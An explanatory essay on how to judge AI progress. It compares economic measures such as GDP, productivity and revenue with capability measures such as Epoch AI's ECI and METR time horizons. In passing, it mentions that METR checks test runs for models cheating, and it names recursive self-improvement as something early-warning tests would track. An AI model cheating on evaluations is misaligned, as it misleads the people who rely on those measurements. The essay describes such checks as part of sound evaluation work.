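# Should AI Progress Be Judged Mainly by Its Near-Term Economic Impact?

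## Three ways to judge progress in AI

People judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by three sorts of evidence: how AI systems perform in tests, which open scientific problems they solve, and how they affect output, productivity and jobs. In late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining scores from many tests into a single scale. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer a day later. But that same month the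 economist Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that signs of AI having raised American productivity were "debatable and not large".

People who judge AI by the index or the theorem will conclude that it is advancing very fast, while those who judge it by productivity will conclude that not much has happened yet. Whether near-term economic impact should be the main yardstick depends on what each measure captures and what the measure will be used for.

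### The three families of measure

A capability measure records what an AI system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare systems. For example, a benchmark might give a model a hundred faulty programs and count how many it repairs. Most benchmarks so far set fairly narrow tasks like this one, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), and models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, even in unrelated subjects. An index such as the ECI would make little sense without that correlation. Nobody is sure why it holds. Developers may buy training data for every subject at once, or there may be some general underlying factor, a little like IQ in people.

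A scientific milestone occurs when AI solves a problem that experts had already recognised as open and important. The Riemann hypothesis qualifies because it dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and had a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A milestone is also evidence of capability, but unlike a benchmark, it has no answer key beforehand. Nobody could have trained a model on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. The proof is also worth having for its own sake, which a repaired test program is not.

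Economic impact means the realised effects of AI on output, productivity, jobs, wages, prices or spending. For example, AI has an economic impact if it helps an insurer's staff settle 1,200 claims a week instead of 1,000, but not if a demonstration only shows that it could settle claims. AI can also affect the economy before it makes anyone more productive. Furman separates its effect on demand, as companies build data centres and rising share prices encourage spending, from its effect on supply, as people use it to produce more. Building a data centre adds to demand even if the machines inside never do anything useful, so construction spending reflects what investors expect of AI more than what AI has achieved.

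Economic benchmarks measure capability, though their names make them easy to mistake for measures of economic impact. Their tasks come from paid work, but testing a model on them does not change any firm's output. One recent example is GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* as 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, in fields such as chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they thought a test of the best models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, rather than mirror each industry's share of the economy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

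The same split appears in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of several AI companies. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* traces how these definitions have multiplied. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. This is a test of capability, since a machine could pass while people still held every one of those jobs. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funded work on AI risk, preferred the term "transformative AI", which he defined by its effect on the world, a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The choice of definition can determine whether AI is judged to have reached the goal. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether AI now matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, a definition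 that excludes most actual jobs, and answered "almost". Under Karnofsky's definition, the answer would clearly be no, based on economic figures from the same month.

### From invention to economic effect

The three families diverge partly because they measure at different points along one chain. Historians of technology divide this chain into three steps, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan illustrated with electricity in his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The first is invention, in which scientists discover the principles of electromagnetism. The second is innovation, in which others build appliances, because nobody uses raw electricity. The third is diffusion, in which households and factories gradually adopt the appliances. Diffusion means the spread of a technology through firms and society, including the reorganisation of work around it. For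 AI, Narayanan splits diffusion in two, making four steps.

| Link | In software engineering | Measures that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models write better code | Benchmarks, scientific milestones |
| Product | Companies turn models into coding agents | Benchmarks that test the whole agent |
| Early adoption | Programmers try the agents and learn which habits work | Surveys of use, AI companies' revenue |
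| Adaptation | Firms and whole industries reorganise | Output, productivity, jobs, wages |

Progress at one link does not guarantee progress at the next. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark may complete the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a firm can hand those tasks over to it. But it may instead fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, and then the firm has to supervise everything it does. Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished the two cases. The team also found that, over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

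Gains can also be lost between adoption and productivity. According to Narayanan, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. Even instantaneous coding would save only a third of the working day if nothing else changed. Narayanan therefore emphasizes adaptation, which he expects to take decades. He thought it had barely begun by July 2026, even in software.

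Scientific milestones belong to the capability link, but a milestone can also start its own chain. People still have to find uses for a new theorem or a candidate drug, and a drug must pass clinical trials that, as Narayanan points out, often need thousands of people and ten to fifteen years. A laboratory could therefore use AI to make a real discovery in 2026 that would not show up in economic data before the late 2030s.

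The chain is a generalisation from older technologies, and Narayanan says it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. AI could then become more capable without the rest of the economy changing first. He doubts that this alone would put everyone out of work. But the condition matters because a measure taken at the far end of the chain would capture very little of this progress.

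### The economic vocabulary

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. It includes a loaf of bread that a family buys, but doesn't count the flour in it again. It also excludes imports, because they were produced in other countries. Furman estimates that extra spending on American data centres had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because about one percentage point of the spending went on imported equipment.

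Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that sells 1,000 loaves for 100 hours of work has a productivity of ten loaves an hour. The number can rise because the bakers have found a better method, or merely because the owner has bought another oven. To tell these apart, economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain:

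TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

The shares are the portions of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. Say the bakery's output grows by 4% with the same hours and 6% more equipment, and capital's share is one third. Labour productivity has risen by 4%. The equipment accounts for 2 points of that (a third of 6%), and TFP growth accounts for the other 2. When TFP falls, a firm or country gets less out of the same equipment and workers, as the economist Ilian Mihov explained to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

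*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American labour productivity grew roughly 2.5% over the year to early 2026, while total factor productivity (TFP) grew just 0.07% after adjusting for how hard people and machines were worked. The labour productivity figure alone is not enough to credit AI with a boom. Nor does the low TFP figure show that AI had no effect, because TFP is the growth left over after measured inputs are counted, and it does not identify the causes of that growth.

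A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used by many industries but brings large gains only after they make complementary changes. The electric motor, for example, did little for a factory still laid out around a steam engine. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the US Federal Reserve, give three marks of such a technology in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*: wide diffusion, significant follow-on inventions, and continued improvement in the core technology. They judge that AI appears to have all three, but find that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. These findings are consistent, because most of a general-purpose technology's effect takes many years to appear.

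Leading indicators move before the change they are used to track, and lagging indicators move after it. Applications for building permits rise before house-building does, while unemployment often keeps rising for a while after a recession ends. Whether a measure leads or lags depends on what it is compared with. The use of coding agents lags behind the ability of models to write code, but Narayanan treats it as a leading indicator for other professions because programmers adopted agents early.

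### Three uses of a measure

A measure of AI progress can be used to describe the present, forecast the future, or trigger action, and each use has different requirements. A description has to be accurate. A forecast needs a measure that changes early and has some stable relation to what comes later. A trigger, such as a rule that a company must tighten security once its models pass a certain test, has to go off in time and leave little room for argument over whether it has gone off. A measure that suits one use may not suit another. A smoke alarm goes off in time for people to act but can't show what the damage will cost, and the insurer's report that does show the cost arrives a month too late to be a trigger.

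The ECI is good at showing changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The index is a much weaker measure of usefulness at work, as Hong's results show, and its ability to forecast economic effects is so far unproven. Building permits work as an indicator because they usually lead to houses, which can be checked against a long record. No such record links ECI points to money, and Epoch AI itself only hopes that points can one day be converted into revenue. Developers can also pursue high scores while the underlying ability lags, a practice known as "benchmaxxing", and a rule that attached penalties or privileges to a score would give them another reason to do this.

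Productivity statistics measure what has actually happened across an economy, so they reflect cases where a clever tool disappoints in practice. But they arrive late and do not show whether AI caused a change. These limits are tolerable for a government that wants to know whether living standards are rising, but the statistics may be no help at all to one that wants warning of a dangerous system, since that system might have no sales.

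Milestones are most useful as warnings. A proof is either valid or invalid, and it has a clear date. Williams asks in the subtitle of an article whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, treating the theorem as a warning rather than a contribution to number theory. But milestones occur one at a time and at irregular intervals, so it is hard to identify a trend from them. A proof about prime numbers is also weak evidence of whether the same model can run a payroll.

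### What "near-term" and "main" mean

"Near-term" here covers economic effects that have already appeared or would appear within about five years. Someone who believes that economic change is what counts in the end can still reject near-term impact as the measure of progress, because the change takes decades. Carollo and colleagues find small effects to date but think AI will likely have large and persistent ones. For anyone who agrees with them, a weak productivity figure for 2026 is poor evidence of how large AI's effects will eventually be.

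Very few people judge AI progress by a single measure, even if they have a main one. The Federal Reserve economists cite benchmarks as evidence that models are improving, Epoch AI wants its benchmarks to be informative about economic impact, and GDPx tests capability in subjects chosen by where its makers expect AI to be most valuable. Furman, an economist, finds the productivity gains small, but he told 冯 that he is optimistic about them because of what models can already do, since the economy uses only a small part of it. The main measure is the one that prevails when the measures conflict. Test scores, theorems and productivity did not all leap together in 2026, so a ministry planning its retraining budget, or a company deciding how closely to guard its next model, has to give one of them more weight than the others.

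## The case for economic impact as the main measure

### Nadella's criterion

In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI company announcing it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (*Satya Nadella*). He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. If AI was going to be like the Industrial Revolution, it should bring similar growth. GeekWire (2025) reported that he repeated the criterion later that year at a venture capital firm's meeting in Seattle, but applied it only to the developed world.

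Nadella's numbers are imprecise. In a single answer to Patel he mentioned 10%, 7% and 5%, and he put growth in rich countries at about zero after inflation. Official figures show that American GDP grew by 2.8% after inflation in 2024. His historical comparison is weaker still, because the Industrial Revolution would have failed his test. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that growth in that period averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted.

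Nadella also has a financial interest in judging AI by its economic impact. The Decoder noted in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* that Microsoft's cloud business depends on ordinary companies adopting AI widely, and that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. This interest justifies checking his argument but not rejecting it.

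Patel's harder objection was that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, before there were any applications to earn money, and that the people who built the railways did not wait for ticket sales either. Nadella replied that people lost a lot of money on railways. He is willing to build ahead of demand, but he treats what customers pay to run AI models as a "governor" on how far ahead to go. He ultimately judges whether AI has changed the world by economic growth, and uses revenue to guide decisions in the meantime. He needs the second measure because a 10% growth threshold gives the same result every year until the economy crosses it.

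### An older tradition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites this alongside Google's definition, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and a remark by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, that people often take AGI to mean matching humans at all tasks. All three compare machines with people, but only OpenAI's limits the comparison to work that people pay for, which includes processing invoices but not solving crosswords.

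Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI" stresses the scale and speed of change over any particular technical ability (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), and it drops the comparison with people. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she used the term for software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy was doubling about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half, or grow roughly 32% a year. Her analogy with the Industrial Revolution is sounder than Nadella's because she compares accelerations in growth instead of levels. By her figures, world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850.

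Cotra's draft report added the condition that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. A program could therefore meet this definition of transformative on the day its developers finished it, with growth still at 3%, if wide use would bring the acceleration. OpenAI's wording also allows this, since a system might outperform workers whom nobody has yet replaced. Nadella's criterion is stricter because it requires the growth to have happened. The older tradition therefore gives good support for measuring AI progress in economic units, but much weaker support for waiting until the effects appear in the national accounts.

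### Effects are what people care about

The most basic argument for an economic measure is that AI matters because of what it does to people's lives. Cotra said that her colleagues wanted a definition that focused on what could be intensely good or intensely bad about AI, without getting into whether it would be a single program, have feelings, or be able to love. Nadella made a political version of the argument. Microsoft was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and he said the "social permission" to spend on that scale should come from productivity gains across many industries.

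Economic effects are only some of the effects people care about. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. A large change in how people live can also have little effect on growth. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the internet barely had any impact on GDP, yet they still defend growth as an indicator because a qualitative change in its rate would be a good proxy for whatever fundamental change one cares about. Both claims can be true, because a jump to 10% growth would be very strong evidence that something enormous had happened, while the absence of a jump is weak evidence that nothing enormous has. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a more worrying objection, that people could lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk before growth changes at all.

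Cotra also admitted that a definition based on economic effects gives a forecaster little to work with, because it does not describe what the software looks like or what it can do. She therefore based her forecast on an input to AI development, computing power, and estimated when enough of it to train a single transformative model would become affordable. Her estimates of how much computing power that would take spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

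### Buyers and prices

Companies can also game test scores more easily than they can fool customers. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that defining AGI by benchmarks encourages companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful. A paying customer tries out the whole product and sees how many hours staff spend checking its mistakes. A law firm that pays $200,000 a year for contract-review software will probably know by the renewal date whether its lawyers are getting through more contracts.

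Spending on AI is the best evidence of its value when the buyer uses its own money and can see the result. Often the person who uses AI isn't the one who pays, and the result is hard to see. The asset manager DPAM reports in *AI's inflection point* that some companies give each engineer a yearly AI budget worth about half of base salary, partly to raise productivity and partly to attract recruits. Spending to attract recruits is evidence that engineers like having AI, but not that they produce more with it. A first purchase may also be only an experiment, so renewals are better evidence.

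Prices also help solve a problem every broad test faces, which is how much each task should count. If a model can translate contracts and repair programs but cannot fit a boiler, any overall score depends on the weights given to those tasks. Benchmark designers choose the weights themselves, often by counting every question equally, whereas a market already supplies some. *Pathways to AGI* cites a proposal by Mann under which AI becomes transformative once it can pass a test of doing the job for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. In a town with 80 jobs that pay $30,000 and 20 that pay $200,000, a system that could do only the 20 well-paid jobs would pass because they account for 62.5% of the wages, while a system that could do only the other 80 would fail.

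The weights are suitable for estimating how much income is exposed to AI, but rather poor for counting the people affected. They also leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

A subtler problem is that the weights change. Narayanan and Kapoor note that as machines take over a task, it gets cheaper and loses economic value, while people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. If AI translated every contract for a few cents, translation would shrink to a tiny share of the economy, and AI's success at it would almost vanish from the measure. AI might therefore never reach OpenAI's target of "most economically valuable work", however many tasks it took over. One remedy is to fix the weights at the prices of a base year, say 2018, but the measure then describes how well AI could run the economy of that year.

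### Chess, and the end of comparison with people

Supporters of economic measures can argue that impressive feats have been a poor guide to progress. Many people regarded chess as a peak of human thought when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but Deep Blue could not do anybody's job. Even in a general model, skill at chess may not show much. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future system that would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess engine, although language models themselves are mediocre players at best.

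Chess is a good reason not to infer wide ability from one narrow feat, but this argument applies less to the models of 2026, which do well in many unrelated subjects. The remaining argument is that doing well on clearly defined tasks differs from being useful in a job, where much of the work is finding out what the task is.

Most tests compare AI systems with people, and this comparison will also stop being useful once systems exceed human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial superintelligence, argues that comparison with people will then no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones. If experts write an exam and two systems get every answer right, the exam cannot rank them. Economic output has no such ceiling. A system that designs a better battery adds more to output than one that designs a slightly worse one, even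 if no human engineer could have designed either.

Genewein and colleagues list gains in economic productivity as a possible measure for this situation, but only as one example within one of four approaches. The others are to let systems compete against each other, to have AI write tests that separate strong systems from weak ones, and to measure how well systems compress data. Competition already works in chess, where programs far better than any person are ranked by their games against one another. So economic impact would not necessarily have to become the main measure. It also might not always separate the systems. If two of them both keep a company's books perfectly, the company's output will be the same whichever it uses.

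The paper mostly uses "progress" to mean gains in capability. For technology more broadly, it offers an economic yardstick of a century's worth of ordinary GDP growth within a decade, which would be about 22% a year if ordinary growth is 2%. The researchers take the economic measure seriously but do not make it their main one.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further in dismissing comparison with people, calling the exact threshold of human parity "economically and philosophically moot" because human and machine intelligence are specialised in such different ways. It also predicted in February 2026 that AI would transform the global economy over the next 12 to 24 months. Nine months later, Furman could find only debatable gains in American productivity. The prediction has until early 2028 to come true, but it shows that dropping the comparison with people doesn't make economic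 evidence available any sooner.

### Revenue as an early signal

National accounts appear quarterly, and statisticians revise them for years afterwards. AI companies' sales are a much faster economic signal. A May 2026 note introducing Rosenfeld's *A personal letter on transformative AI* put Anthropic's annualised revenue at a reported $45 billion, five times the $9 billion of December 2025. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a year, so $45 billion means about $3.75 billion a month.

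Some people who expect AI to become a large share of the economy within a decade base much of their case on the rapid growth of AI revenue. They argue that hype can explain high share prices, which depend on hopes for the future, much more easily than steady payments from people who use a product every day. Revenue also needs less interpretation than a test score, because nobody has to argue that the tasks were realistic. On this view, sceptics who think large effects are many decades away must explain why such rapid growth should slow soon.

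The complaint that AI earns little revenue is certainly out of date. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* reported that doubts about AI often centred on very high valuations and minimal revenue. By early 2026, a panel at the Swiss business school IMD, described in *AI bubble or real shift* (2026), said the critical difference from the dot-com bubble was that real money was changing hands. But the panel also opened with an estimate that $400 billion of recent investment would need to generate $2 trillion in revenue by 2030 to pay off, so even very fast sales growth could disappoint the investors who paid for the data centres.

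It is less clear how well revenue measures usefulness. Companies with investors' money to spend can sell below cost, and customers may buy at a discount what they would refuse at full price. Critics also worry about "circular financing", in which suppliers invest in AI companies that spend the money on those same suppliers' products. DPAM, an investment firm with money in the sector, replies that customers now pay according to how much they use and use more when it makes them more productive, so revenue is "directly tied to economic output". This assumes the point in dispute, because usage records show that a customer used the model but not whether the customer got anything worthwhile done.

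Changes in price can make revenue overstate or understate AI's economic impact. A company with few rivals can increase its revenue by raising prices, without improving its product. Strong competition has the opposite effect. If the price halves and customers do twice as much with AI, revenue stays flat. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that puts the fall at thirteenfold. Revenue may therefore understate how fast the use of AI is growing. Nadella expects open-source models to keep any single company from taking the whole market, and he told Patel that the big winners would be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies. If he is right, most of the benefit will not appear in AI companies' revenue.

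The most serious objection is to extrapolating from revenue. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing fivefold every five months from today's $45 billion, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in just under two years. Growth has to slow before then, and where it slows depends on what AI can do, how quickly firms can put it to use and how much they will pay. A chart of past sales doesn't show any of these. Someone who extrapolates revenue to show that AI will do most paid work has already assumed that it can. The objection is still strong at today's revenue, but it would weaken as revenue grew, because only a product that did a great deal of the world's work could earn several trillion dollars a year.

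Nadella has been cautious about such projections too. In a later interview with Patel, quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, he was asked whether he believed AI companies' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue for 2027–28, and he answered by talking about market incentives. Anthropic's reported sales have since reached nearly half that rate, so he may turn out to have been too cautious. Revenue is still the best early economic evidence available. It is good evidence that demand for AI is large and growing, but only indirect evidence of what buyers gain.

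### A property of the world or of the system?

Narayanan and Kapoor share the economic view's priorities, which makes their criticism of it more damaging. In 2025, after OpenAI released its o3 model, they sorted definitions of AGI by whether they rest on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings. Definitions based on internals depend on whether the system really understands causes, or can reason and plan as people do. Researchers have great trouble observing any of this, and when they test behaviour instead, as in the Turing test, machines can pass without the humanlike internals. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores, which have the problems already described.

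They classify OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as one based on impact. They call it potentially very useful because impact is what interests them, and they agree that AI meeting it would be unquestionably important. But they say it describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do. They therefore call it "a category error" to test in a laboratory whether a model outperforms people at their jobs.

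A trial can provide some evidence about an AI system without reproducing the whole economy, just as employers can learn about job applicants by testing them. Hong's comparison of six models on Epoch AI's own work was a similar trial. But such a trial can't show what will happen once thousands of firms, regulators and customers have adjusted to the system, and the effects on output depend on that adjustment. Suppose two countries had the same model, but one let it prescribe routine medicines and the other required a doctor to approve each prescription. After five years, the first country might have much cheaper healthcare. That difference would reflect the two countries' laws and would be no evidence about whether the model had improved.

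The distinction supports the economic view against anyone who treats a high score or a company's announcement as proof that the world has changed. But it also limits what the view can claim, because growth figures measure AI together with everything people have built around it. A disappointing figure might mean that the models are poor or that diffusion has barely started. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that impact definitions are of no practical use for anticipating where that slow process will end, and that people can only judge in retrospect whether a system was AGI. Nadella's criterion has the same problem, since growth of 10% would confirm that AI had transformed the economy some years too late to help anyone prepare.

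Even Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for recursive self-improvement, which they accept might have sudden effects while wider diffusion stayed slow. They want early warning systems for that possibility, and those systems would have to track what AI can do inside the laboratories that build it.

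## The case for measuring capabilities directly

### Earlier and closer to the system

AI must be able to do a task before anyone can profit from using it for that task. Capability measures can therefore show progress before economic measures do, which is the main reason to prefer them. Early warning systems of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor want depend on this lead time.

Testing is also quick. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter gave the model's ECI score two days later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the thousand or so test runs for one model should take about a day, but breakdowns and checks for cheating usually extend this to at least one or two weeks.

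Capability tests give results quickly enough for forecasters to find out early that they were wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model then could handle tasks of about five hours. By early March another model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Nobody could have checked a forecast of 2026 productivity growth that soon.

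A test result also depends on far fewer things than an economic statistic does. A recession could halve what firms spend on AI without making any model worse or changing its test scores. Scores do depend on more than the model, though. METR runs each model inside a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and a worse scaffold may lower the same model's score.

Finally, testers can examine uses that have no legitimate market, for example by measuring how well a model breaks into a practice network. Epoch AI thinks cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably giving cause for alarm even before an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also thinks a full set of benchmarks on AI research would be a leading indicator of recursive self-improvement. But such tests are expensive, and the research that matters most happens inside companies that outsiders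 can barely observe. Tests give early warning only of systems that testers can access, and METR warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

No single benchmark can track AI for long, because a test that was hard for the models of 2023 is trivial for those of 2026. Epoch AI addresses this by linking many benchmarks. Suppose two schools set different exams and a few pupils sit both. Those pupils' results show which exam is harder, so a teacher can compare pupils who sat only one. In the same way, models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took different ones.

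Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the statistics, which come from educational testing. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two come from applying the same formula to the highest scores of late 2026.

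| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, so Epoch AI doesn't decide which benchmarks are hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and it gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values.

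The last step rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in the best score over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend of about 14 points a year, that is around four months of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later. The gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 is wider than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

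### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures AI capability by the length of tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a human expert needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

To estimate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times for a task, it uses experts' estimates, as it does for some tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the success rates.

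Say an agent succeeds in 89% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 67% at one-hour tasks, 33% at four-hour tasks and 11% at 16-hour tasks. This curve fits those results, with *t* as the human time in hours:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(0.7 × log₂(t/2)))

The logarithm is the number of doublings from two hours to *t*. At two hours it is zero and the success rate is 50%, so the agent's time horizon is two hours. The success rate reaches 80% at about 30 minutes, so a firm that needs that level of reliability would have to plan around a horizon only a quarter as long.

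A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a regular member of staff would often be quicker. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

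The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models after enlarging its set of tasks and reported that the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blogger could not test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate too.

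### Saturation and METR's November update

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable. In the ARC-AGI column above, a five-point difference in ECI corresponds to only half a percentage point, which a few faulty questions could hide. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give the example of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which models passed human level within eighteen months. They argue that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the models that take it. As models improve, testers need harder questions, which fewer people can write.

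Designers can't easily avoid this by making one very broad test. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while the same number spread over a wide range gives noisy results everywhere.

In early 2026, METR had too few very long tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 to fail at, so it couldn't measure the model's limits precisely. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours, but Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

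METR updated its tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year. If a working week is 40 hours, the best models have reached a level that Cotra thought they had only about a one-in-five chance of passing in 2026.

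Longer tasks solve the problem only for a while, and they cost more to time. Paying several experts to complete a one-hour task is cheap, but paying them to complete a month-long one is expensive, so the times for the longest tasks are the most likely to be guesses.

Epoch AI deals with saturation by continually linking new benchmarks to old ones. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof", which is true as long as somebody keeps producing harder tests. Even then, the scale is least certain at the top. Ho and colleagues note that few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

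### Why scores in different fields rise together

The ECI depends on the correlation between scores on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this correlation by checking how well a single number for each model could reproduce its individual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, that number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark, although the single-benchmark comparisons often included very few models.

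To use the index as a warning, we need to know which of Epoch AI's two explanations for the correlation is right. If a general factor drives the scores, perhaps how long a model can keep a line of reasoning coherent, then a high ECI helps predict performance even on tasks nobody has thought to test. If companies are improving each field separately, it helps predict performance mainly in the fields they have chosen.

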